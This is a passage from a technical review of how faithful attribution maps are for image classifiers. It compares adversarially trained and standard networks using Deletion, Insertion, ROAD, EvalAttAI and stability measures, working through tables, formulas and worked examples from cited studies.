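| ResNet-50 | 0.89 / 0.56 | 0.125 / 0.078 | 0.140 / 0.139 | 0.585 / 0.500 | 0.66 / 0.89 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.174 / 0.065 | 0.193 / 0.098 | 0.682 / 0.589 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.091 / 0.043 | 0.105 / 0.105 | 0.490 / 0.343 | 0.56 / 0.84 |

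The robust networks' advantage on Deletion disappears except on DenseNet-161, and on GoogLeNet the standard network is now ahead. The Insertion result reverses, with the robust network ahead on all five architectures. The same reversal occurs for Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For Grad-CAM, RISE, LIME and Extremal Perturbation, the robust network still has the lower Insertion score on four of the five architectures. This roughly matches the box tests, where only gradient-based maps improved.

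The figures are approximate because they come from dividing one average by another rather than dividing image by image. Even after division, Deletion favours the less confident network and Insertion penalises it, because the same drop in class score removes a larger share of its confidence. The class probability comes from a softmax, so if the other class scores stay fixed, lowering the class score by 1 divides the odds of the class by $e \approx 2.72$. A network at 0.89 drops to 0.75, which is 84% of where it started, while a network at 0.56 drops to 0.32, which is 57%. This bias therefore probably does not explain the improvement of the robust networks' gradient maps on Insertion.

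We can avoid comparing confidence between networks by comparing two attribution methods on the same network and checking whether their order changes with training. Grad-CAM had a higher Insertion score than the plain gradient on all five standard networks, but a lower one on all five robust networks. Deletion scores show no such reversal. Grad-CAM beats the gradient on three of the five standard networks and on every robust network except AlexNet, where the two are almost equal.

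The change on Insertion still doesn't necessarily mean that the gradient became more faithful. Insertion adds scattered pixels to a grey canvas when it follows a gradient map, but a solid patch when it follows Grad-CAM. A standard network wasn't trained on images of scattered pixels and may handle them badly, while Nourelahi and colleagues cite work showing that robust networks filter out such fine-grained noise. A robust network could therefore regain confidence sooner from any scattered set of pixels, including a random one.

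A random ranking would test this, and many studies use one as a baseline, but the result depends on whether one subtracts the scores or divides them. Suppose that in the invented example a random ranking reduces relative confidence through 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, an area of 0.55. In absolute terms, the random ranking scores 0.49 on the standard network and 0.31 on the robust one. Subtracting each network's Deletion score from its random score leaves 0.19 for the standard network and 0.12 for the robust one, so the standard network's map now appears better, although the relative curves are again identical. Dividing each Deletion score by the random score gives 0.61 for both.

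Dividing by a random baseline corrects for overall confidence and for a general tolerance of missing pixels, but not for a difference in how many pixels the networks rely on, as in the earlier example of two linear classifiers that use 10 and 100 pixels.

Researchers can also match the two networks' confidence before the test. They can keep only images on which both networks are about equally confident, but these may be unusually easy images for the robust network and unusually hard ones for the standard network. Or they can divide all of a network's class scores by a constant before computing probabilities, choosing the constant so that both networks have the same average confidence. This doesn't change the predictions or the order of pixels in the gradient map of a class score. But it matches confidence only on intact images, and the networks may still react differently to grey patches,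 which is the problem that *Robust Infidelity* describes for masked text.

### Filling the gaps

Grey patches are a problem even when comparing methods on a single network, because the network was not trained on images containing them. Nourelahi and colleagues add that grey or black can be meaningful, like the dark background in a picture of a lit match. Rong and colleagues, who also analysed how masks reveal an image's class, introduced Remove and Debias (ROAD), which is meant to fill each gap so that neither the network nor a person can easily tell where it was.

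ROAD replaces every missing pixel by a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones. A missing pixel's neighbours may also be missing, so ROAD sets up one equation for each missing pixel and solves them all together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by their exact linear relation to their neighbours. The method depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89.

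ROAD fills in the removed pixels and measures the original network's accuracy on the altered images. It usually removes the most important pixels first, so a steep fall in accuracy means a good map. It can also remove the least important pixels first, in which case accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

The case for skipping retraining comes from an experiment in which Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with and without it. When they filled removed pixels with a constant value, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.15 if the most important pixels were removed first and 0.09 if the least important were. With ROAD's way of filling pixels, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94. Evaluating one method with ROAD took 33 seconds, versus 3,903 for remove and retrain.

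ROAD still has problems. Rong and colleagues found that the two removal orders still disagree about some methods, though they think a map can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Song and colleagues found that smoothing a map, which adds no information about the network, improved its ROAD score in most of their comparisons. This may be because the filling rule restores scattered pixels almost intact from the known pixels around them but turns a large hole into a smooth blur. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which uses ROAD on images of burn scars, says that it reduces some artefacts of removal but does not eliminate every shift away from the training data. Park and colleagues note that the rule's reliance on neighbouring pixels restricts ROAD to images.

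Because ROAD measures accuracy, a network's confidence does not enter the score directly. It can enter indirectly, since a network whose top class leads the runner-up by only a little may change its prediction after losing less evidence. Some researchers also report ROAD in terms of the network's output instead of accuracy, which brings the confound back. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on interactions between groups of pixels, uses the average drop

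$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $f$ is the output for the predicted class, $x^{(0)}$ the original image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ of $L$ removal steps. A higher value counts as more faithful. In the invented example, the standard network scores 0.56 and the robust one 0.35. The drop cannot exceed the starting confidence, so this version favours the standard network where the ordinary Deletion score favours the robust one. *H-Sets* uses the score to compare methods, for which the starting output is the same, so its own results do not suffer from this.

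### Traffic signs

In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) used ROAD to compare networks trained in different ways. They trained VGG-16 networks on two traffic-sign datasets, LISA (47 types of American sign) and GTSRB (43 types of German sign), and a ResNet-18 on LISA. Besides standard and adversarial training, they tried removing 10% to 20% of a network's weights (pruning) before or after training. For each network they computed plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

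The effect of adversarial training on the ROAD curves changed from one setting to the next:

| Setting | Clean accuracy, standard / adversarial | ROAD result for the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| LISA, VGG-16, ε = 0.01 | 97.6% / 97.5% | Accuracy falls slowly, as for the standard network |
| LISA, VGG-16, ε = 0.1 | 97% / 93% | Some improvement over the standard network |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 98.3% / 84.2% | Steepest fall until about half the pixels are gone, while the standard network's curve is almost flat |
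| GTSRB, VGG-16 | About 99% for both | Least faithful of all the networks |

Pruned networks usually had the steepest curves on LISA, and Suwal and colleagues recommend pruning as the better way to get reliable maps. On GTSRB, however, the curves of standard and pruned networks overlapped.

The maps' appearance doesn't explain the faithfulness results. At ε = 0.01, adversarial training made the gradient maps of the VGG-16 on LISA look noisier and lowered their Gini index, a measure of sparsity, by 0.03. Suwal and colleagues link the noisy maps to weak faithfulness. But on GTSRB, adversarial training raised the index by 0.03, and those maps were the least faithful. On LISA with ResNet-18, adversarial training lowered the index by 0.03, and the ROAD curve became steeper.

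The noisy maps on LISA are unusual. Suwal and colleagues attribute them to the images' low resolution, but other researchers found that adversarial training makes maps sparser on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are also small. A weak attack seems a likelier cause. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is less than a third of the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.1, the maps did look cleaner, although the Gini index hardly changed. Suwal and colleagues report accuracy only on clean images, so it is unclear how robust any of these networks were.

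The study also treats a steeper curve as a sign of a more faithful map, whichever network produced it. Suwal and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-18's maps on LISA are unfaithful because its curve is flat. But the network may still recognise a stop sign from its colour and outline after ROAD has filled in thousands of pixels, in which case even an accurate map would give a nearly flat curve. A pruned network, on the other hand, might lose accuracy quickly because it copes poorly with any damage to the image. Comparing each curve with that of a random pixel ranking on the same network would separate these cases, but Suwal and colleagues describe no such comparison.

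### Nudging pixels instead of removing them

If removing pixels causes the problem, one alternative is to change them only slightly. Nielsen and colleagues developed *EvalAttAI* (Evaluating Attributions by Adding Incrementally) to do this, partly because Deletion and Insertion had contradicted each other in their experiments.

In those experiments, they tested six attribution methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced up to 45% of the pixels with the mean colour, in steps of 5%, and divided the accuracy at each step by the accuracy under a random ranking. Every method except Grad-CAM beat the random ranking on Deletion, but only Grad-CAM beat it on Insertion. For the standard network, Integrated Gradients came first on Deletion and last on Insertion. The rank correlation between the methods' order on Deletion and their order on Insertion is −0.83 for the standard network, and −0.89 and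 −0.71 for the two networks that they call robust.

Confidence cannot be the cause here, since each ranking compares methods on a single network. Random pixels may have an advantage on Insertion because they give a coarse impression of the whole picture, while top-ranked pixels may cover only part of it. The Grad-CAM result should also be interpreted cautiously, because Nielsen and colleagues applied the method to the first convolutional layer instead of the usual last one.

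EvalAttAI removes nothing. It adds a scaled copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image, again and again:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon\,a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

Here ε is a step size, not a perturbation budget. At each step, pixels with high scores change the most and those with scores near zero hardly change. The researchers then measure accuracy on the altered images. They argue that if the map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly, and faster than when they add random noise instead of the map.

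The study compared three networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on three sets of small medical images of colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. The first was a standard ResNet-18, and the second was the same architecture trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The third was a Bayesian network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value and passes the uncertainty through its layers.

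Only plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise on all networks. Some methods scored better on the robust networks and some did not, and no network had better maps than the others across methods and datasets. The only consistent difference between networks was that the Bayesian network did best with plain gradients. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that robust networks may not be more explainable in general, even though their maps look more plausible.

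The study included no adversarially trained networks, so it does not settle the question for them. Training on random noise protects a network against random noise, but an attack is a search for the worst change within a size limit. The noise-trained network may therefore be much less resistant to attacks than a PGD-trained one, and its gradients may be closer to those of a standard network. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained and Bayesian networks were also much less accurate than the standard one, at 70% and 68% compared with 84%.

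EvalAttAI would have a different problem on adversarially trained networks. Adding a gradient to an image is close to what an attack such as PGD does, and adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction under such steps. The better the training works, the more slowly accuracy falls and the less faithful the map appears. However, Nielsen and colleagues describe their maps both as gradients of the class score and as derived from the loss. Adding the gradient of the true class's score would raise that score, so accuracy should fall only if the map points in the opposite direction.

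Two linear classifiers illustrate this. Suppose both classify an image correctly with a margin of 1, and the weight vector $w$ has length 4 for the standard classifier and length 1 for the robust one. Each classifier's gradient map is $w$, up to sign. One EvalAttAI step against the correct class moves the image by $0.1\,w$ and lowers the margin by $0.1\,\|w\|^2$, which is 1.6 for the standard classifier and 0.1 for the robust one. The standard classifier is wrong after one step, while the robust one takes more than ten. By this test the standard classifier's map is far more faithful, although both maps are perfectly faithful.

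Rescaling every map to the same length narrows the gap but does not close it. Each step of length 0.1 lowers the standard classifier's margin by 0.4 and the robust one's by 0.1, so the standard classifier fails after three steps and the robust one needs more than ten. Comparing each map with random noise of the same length does not close the gap either, because the noise barely changes either classifier's margin.

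The test also favours the gradient over other attribution methods. For a small step of fixed length, no direction raises the loss faster than the gradient of the loss, so any other map can at best tie with it. Nielsen and colleagues say they expected the plain gradient to win because it works directly on the unmodified network. But a map such as Integrated Gradients measures what the pixels contributed relative to a blank image, and EvalAttAI penalises it for that difference. EvalAttAI's scores show how well a map predicts the effect of small changes, but not whether it identifies the parts of the image that the network needed to reach its decision.

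## Cases where a clean look and faithfulness separate

Guided backpropagation gives a clean drawing of the object, but the drawing barely changes when the network's weights are random. The gradient of an ordinary linear digit classifier looks cluttered but explains the classifier exactly. A map can also be neither clean nor faithful. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) presents an altered copy of VGG19, an ImageNet network, that gives the same class probabilities as the original. Heat maps computed from the copy's raw class scores highlight the upper left corner of the picture, whichever class the network assigns.

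| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Gradient of an adversarially trained network on BlockMNIST, which marks only the digit (covering patches of the image gives the same result) | Guided backpropagation, which keeps the object's outline when the weights are random |
| **Not plausible** | Gradient of a standard linear classifier that tells fives from sevens, which looks cluttered but equals the weights | Class-score heat maps of the altered VGG19, which mark the same corner for every class |

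Ordinary deep networks trained on photographs are harder to place in the table, because the right cell for their maps can depend on which output one differentiates and how large a change to the image one considers.

### Same predictions, different map

A classifier converts its raw class scores $f_i$, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function $p_i = e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this number can vary with the image. For any function $g(x)$, a network with logits $f_i(x) + g(x)$ makes the same predictions with the same confidence, but the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$.

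An invented classifier takes two pixels and has two classes, with logits $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = -x_1$, so it ignores the second pixel. A second version adds $g(x) = 5x_2$ to both logits. We can compare the two on the image $(1, 1)$, whose true class is the first.

| | Original | With $5x_2$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 and −1 | 6 and 4 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the class 1 logit | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
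| Gradient of the loss | (−0.24, 0) | (−0.24, 0) |

The logit gradient of the second version is far larger at the second pixel than at the first, although changing the second pixel never changes any probability. The loss gradient is $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\nabla f_k$, and the factors $p_k - y_k$ sum to zero, so any term common to all the logits cancels.

The same trick can make a map cleaner. Adding $\tfrac{c}{2}\|x\|^2$ to every logit adds $c\,x$ to every logit gradient, and for a large $c$ the map becomes a copy of the image. On handwritten digits with a black background, it would trace the digit. The network would be as vulnerable to attacks as before, because its probabilities and loss would be the same.

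Comparing robust and standard networks by logit gradients alone could therefore rank two networks differently even if they gave identical probabilities for every image. This cannot explain the main retraining results, since Kim and colleagues used loss gradients and Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with both logit and loss gradients. But it is a reason to repeat any comparison that uses only logit gradients.

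Loss gradients approach zero when the network is confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise from training can then easily dominate them. Standard networks are usually more confident than robust ones, so part of the noise in their loss-gradient maps may come from confidence. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, fast ripple to the loss, like the one in the earlier one-pixel network, can greatly change the gradient while hardly changing the loss. Unlike the logit shift, the ripple does alter the function.

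For two classes, the gradient of $f_1 - f_2$ avoids both the shift and the shrinking. In the example, this gradient is $(2, 0)$ for both versions.

The problem can arise without anyone tampering with a network. According to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), two training runs can produce networks with the same outputs and the same probability gradients near an image but very different logit gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that researchers do not clearly distinguish between explaining logits and explaining probabilities, and that the performance of gradient methods fluctuates considerably between the two. Explaining logits gave better localisation in that benchmark, even though logit gradients can differ between networks with the same outputs.

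Multiplying by the input creates a similar problem. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function of a handwritten digit, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical, but their gradient × input maps differ, as do their Integrated Gradients maps if both use a zero baseline. A black background pixel is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, so gradient × input gives it a score of zero in the first and minus its gradient in the second. In the earlier five-coordinate example, multiplying by the input removed feature leakage from the empty coordinates only because they were encoded as zero.

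### What a clean logit gradient may describe

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation based on reading the logits as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images, $p(x, y=i) \propto e^{f_i(x)}$. Under this reading, the logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of class $i$. Classification depends only on the differences between the logits, but this density also depends on their common part. A clean logit gradient might therefore show what the network treats as a typical cat rather than what it uses to tell cats from dogs.

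Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea with four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Three had an extra training term. The first, score matching, pulls the hidden density towards the distribution of real images, the second pushes it away from that distribution, and the third penalises the gradient's length. To generate images of a class, they started from random inputs and followed each network's logit gradient. They then measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the class.

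| Network | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Density pushed away | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The network with the density pushed away had the noisiest gradients of the four but classified photographs better than the score-matched network. How a logit gradient looks is thus a poor guide to how well the network distinguishes classes.

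Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured accuracy. When each network was tested with its own maps, the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were the most accurate. Those networks may simply tolerate damaged images better, so a second test used all four sets of maps to select pixels but only the ordinary network to classify the results. The maps of the two regularised networks still gave higher accuracy than the ordinary network's maps.

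Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the regularised networks have more explanatory gradients. That may be true for large changes to the image, where a local gradient can be a bad guide. But a map from another network contains no information about the ordinary network beyond what the two have in common. It may score better because it marks the object as a compact patch and leaves the background to be removed, which would help with almost any classifier. Ranking pixels from the image alone, without a network, would show how much of the gain comes from this. Srinivas and Fleuret also conjecture that adversarial training has effects similar to those of score matching, but they did not test this.

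### Patterns that people do not see

The scattered gradient of a standard network would be faithful if the network really did use scattered, faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it does. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the image, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb E[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robust if the correlation stays positive under the worst allowed change to each image:

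$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. To find out whether such features alone are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took each training image and chose a target class for it, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
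2. They changed the image very slightly until a standard network classified it as the target class.
3. They labelled the changed image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
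| Slightly changed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Slightly changed images, target set by the rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from traces of robust features in the changes, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh that found a small such effect. The fixed rule removes this explanation. If the rule relabels dogs as "cats", the new network learns from the visible content to call dogs cats, which is wrong on the test set. It could reach 43.7% only by learning from the faint changes.

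This matters for attribution maps because an attack computes those changes from input gradients. The new network learned the real classes from accumulated gradient steps, so the steps must contain information about the classes even though they look like static to a person. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods such as SmoothGrad, which clean up a map by imposing assumptions on it, hide features that the model uses to make predictions.

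A simple model in the same paper shows how robust training can produce a more intuitive gradient at a cost in accuracy. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, with mean $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier is linear with gradient $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Robust training against ℓ2 attacks learns the same mean but, for small budgets, replaces $\Sigma$ by

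$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. Suppose $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and the two pixels have variances 1 and 0.01. Both pixels are equally informative, since each has a mean equal to its standard deviation. The standard gradient is $(1, 10)$, about 79° away from the line that joins the two class means. With $\lambda = 10$ the robust gradient is about $(0.84, 0.73)$, which is only 35° away. Accuracy on clean data falls from 92% to 86%, because the robust classifier now makes little use of the second pixel. Both gradients are exact.

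The feature leakage objection is that gradients of standard classifiers also mark regions that carry no information about the label. In BlockMNIST, the null block never carries such information, so marks there cannot reflect a faint predictive pattern. The experiment with changed labels does not answer this objection. It shows that standard networks respond to patterns that the attack adds and that are real evidence for a class, but not that the original photograph contained such a pattern at the marked pixels.

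In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated picture and altered it until a chosen network's last-layer features matched those of a training image. When the chosen network was standard, the altered pictures mostly still resembled the unrelated ones, yet ordinary training on them gave good accuracy. When it was robust, ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a considerably robust network. This experiment comes closer to showing which patterns a network uses, but it doesn't settle the question. In a training image of a dog, the standard network may have obtained its features from the visible ears, and the alteration may have reproduced the same values through faint patterns.

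More direct evidence is that accuracy on natural images falls when non-robust features are missing from the training set, a finding that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses in discussing the work. This suggests that unmodified photographs contain these patterns and that standard networks use them. The essay also reports that people matched the machine's labels well above chance for two kinds of adversarial image, so some of the patterns may not be entirely invisible. A standard network's scattered map therefore probably reflects a real dependence on faint patterns, but any single mark in it could still be a leak.

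### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

Researchers often say that robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that changing an image along the gradient for a class makes it look more like that class to a person. Two groups obtained aligned gradients without training on attacked images, and their results address the link between appearance and robustness from opposite directions.

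Kaur and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network $f$ by its average over Gaussian noise, $\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E[f(x + \eta)]$ with $\eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$. This average changes slowly enough that one can certify that no attack below a certain ℓ2 size changes the prediction. Using a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet pictures, they changed images along the averaged gradient of a target logit, estimated from 20 noisy copies per step. The images came to resemble the target class. High noise levels tended to produce one coherent object, while low levels scattered pieces of the object over the picture. The evidence is entirely visual, with no test of faithfulness.

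The averaged gradient they followed has the same formula as a SmoothGrad map of the underlying network. It is the exact gradient of the smoothed network's averaged logit, but it gives a blurred account of the underlying network and may hide some of that network's sensitivities. Whether the map is faithful depends on which of the two networks someone uses to make decisions.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a possible reason for the alignment. For a classifier trained on noisy images, it differentiates the loss with respect to the noise level and finds a term that acts as a gradient-alignment objective.

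Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question by training for the look directly. Their networks see only unmodified images, and the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\sum_{t}\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second encourages the gradient of each logit $t$ to point in the same direction as a target $g(x,t)$. Nobody knows the "right" gradient, so Ganz and colleagues used stand-ins. The simplest is $g(x,t) = r_t - x$, which points from the image to a representative $r_t$ of class $t$. The representative can be a single training image, the class mean or the image in the class most similar to $x$. They also extracted targets from diffusion models.

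The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. They outperformed adversarially trained networks when data were scarce and when the models were vision transformers trained from scratch. Adding the alignment term to adversarial training raised robustness by up to 2.24 percentage points against the kind of attack used in training and up to 5.25 against other kinds. Networks with better-aligned gradients were also more robust.

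The alignment term acts on logit gradients, so a network could satisfy much of it without changing any prediction. The mean images of the CIFAR-10 classes are blurs that resemble one another, so the targets $r_t - x$ are probably similar for every class. The network could therefore add a large multiple of $-\tfrac12\|x - \bar r\|^2$ to all the logits, where $\bar r$ is the average of the class means. The results suggest that training did more than this, because a common shift could not have made the networks more robust. Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by changing images to raise a class's probability, which a common shift does not affect.

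Kaur and colleagues show that a robust network can have aligned gradients without adversarial training, and Ganz and colleagues show that training for aligned gradients brings robustness. Neither result concerns faithfulness. If $r_t$, the image that represents the cat class in Ganz and colleagues' training, is a single photograph of a cat on a sofa, the training rewards a cat gradient that points to the sofa as well as the cat. Once a network is trained to have good-looking gradients, their appearance is no longer independent evidence of what the network learned.

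### Cleaner but less stable

Bhusal and colleagues compared three networks on each of three datasets. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had adversarial training plus a layer that blurs early feature maps. They averaged each score over 1,000 test images that all three networks classify correctly. Each cell gives the scores for the ordinary network, the adversarially trained network and the network with the blurring layer, in that order.

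| Dataset and map | Sparsity (Gini index) | Instability | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
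| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less stable in all six rows. The instability measure, relative output stability, searches the neighbourhood of an image $x$ for the nearby image $x'$ with the same prediction that maximises

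$$\frac{\big\|\,(\phi(x) - \phi(x'))/\phi(x)\,\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the map, $z$ is the vector of logits, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means the map changes a lot while the logits change little.

The numerator divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's attribution, which penalises sparse maps. Suppose a dense map $(1, 1)$ changes to $(1.1, 1.1)$ and a sparse map $(1, 0.01)$ changes to $(1, 0.03)$, with the same change in the logits. The relative changes are $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0, 2)$, so the sparse map scores about 14 times worse, although it moved by only 0.02 in absolute terms and the dense one by 0.14. Robust training also makes the logits steadier, which shrinks the denominator and makes the score worse still.

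Adversarial training made the maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, but they measured stability by the structural similarity of the maps before and after, and blank regions raise that score. Sparsity alone might therefore produce both sides of the reported trade-off. Measuring the angle between the two maps would avoid both biases.

Blurring the feature maps reduced the instability, though by only 0.01 for CIFAR-10 gradients. The effect also depended on the filter. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered the plain gradient's instability to 10.01, below that of the ordinary network, but raised that of Integrated Gradients to 11.94.

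The ROAD scores rose with adversarial training in three of the six rows, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.01 in the two Fashion-MNIST rows. The score is the average fall in the network's output as the top-ranked pixels are removed. Bhusal and colleagues call this output the "model output", and elsewhere they define the function they explain as the logit of the predicted class. If they used logits here too, the score depends on the scale of the logits and on any shift common to all of them, which is why Srinivas and Fleuret advise against measuring logits in such tests. If they used probabilities, the confidence confound would favour the ordinary network, and the gains on CIFAR-10 would be more impressive. Either way, the scores are modest evidence that adversarial training makes the maps more faithful, and there was no gain on Fashion-MNIST, where the maps became sparsest.

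The CIFAR-10 results also depend on an unusual network. It was trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the common 8/255, yet its 54.3% accuracy under attack is higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network at the smaller budget. The test attack may have been weaker than the one used in training.

The difference was much larger in people's ratings than in the ROAD scores. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision, without revealing which network each map came from. For each of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, students saw one map per network and rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted the classification based on the explanation.

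| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

All differences in the ratings were statistically significant. The students described the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete.

These ratings measure plausibility. The students could not check a map against the network's computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg's first rule excludes such ratings as evidence of faithfulness. The trust ratings are also somewhat worrying because, over the two datasets together, the students trusted the adversarially trained network's classifications more than the ordinary network's, although the adversarially trained network was about 10 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images in each dataset (79.9% against 89.9% on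 Fashion-MNIST, 80.5% against 90.9% on CIFAR-10).

### A stable map and a robust network

Wang and colleagues define prediction robustness as the label staying the same within a small ball around the image, and attribution robustness as the map staying similar within that ball. A function that cannot change quickly tends to have both, so training for prediction robustness often produces attribution robustness too. Two recent studies give reasons to measure them separately.

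Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to the usual test of a map's stability, which adds a small disturbance to the image and checks whether the map changes. In one of their examples, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the disturbed images, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. If the network's output changes that much, a faithful map should change too, and the test would blame the attribution method for the network's fragility. Their alternative compares the map only with maps of images that the network itself treats as similar:

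$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. They train a small generative network for each image to produce such neighbours, then average the distance between the maps.

The idea is sound for comparing attribution methods on one network, but it would have two problems when comparing a robust network with a standard one. The condition uses a single logit, so shifting all of an image's logits equally could change which images count as similar without changing any probability. The score is also a plain distance between maps, so it favours networks with small gradients, which robust networks tend to have.

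Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) avoid both problems in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They differentiate log-probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit, and rescale every map to length 1. To measure sensitivity, they search for the small disturbance that most changes the map's direction while changing the log-probabilities little. The score is 0 if the direction never changes and at most about 2. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNette.

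| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Ordinary with a large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, smoother activation function put in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 |

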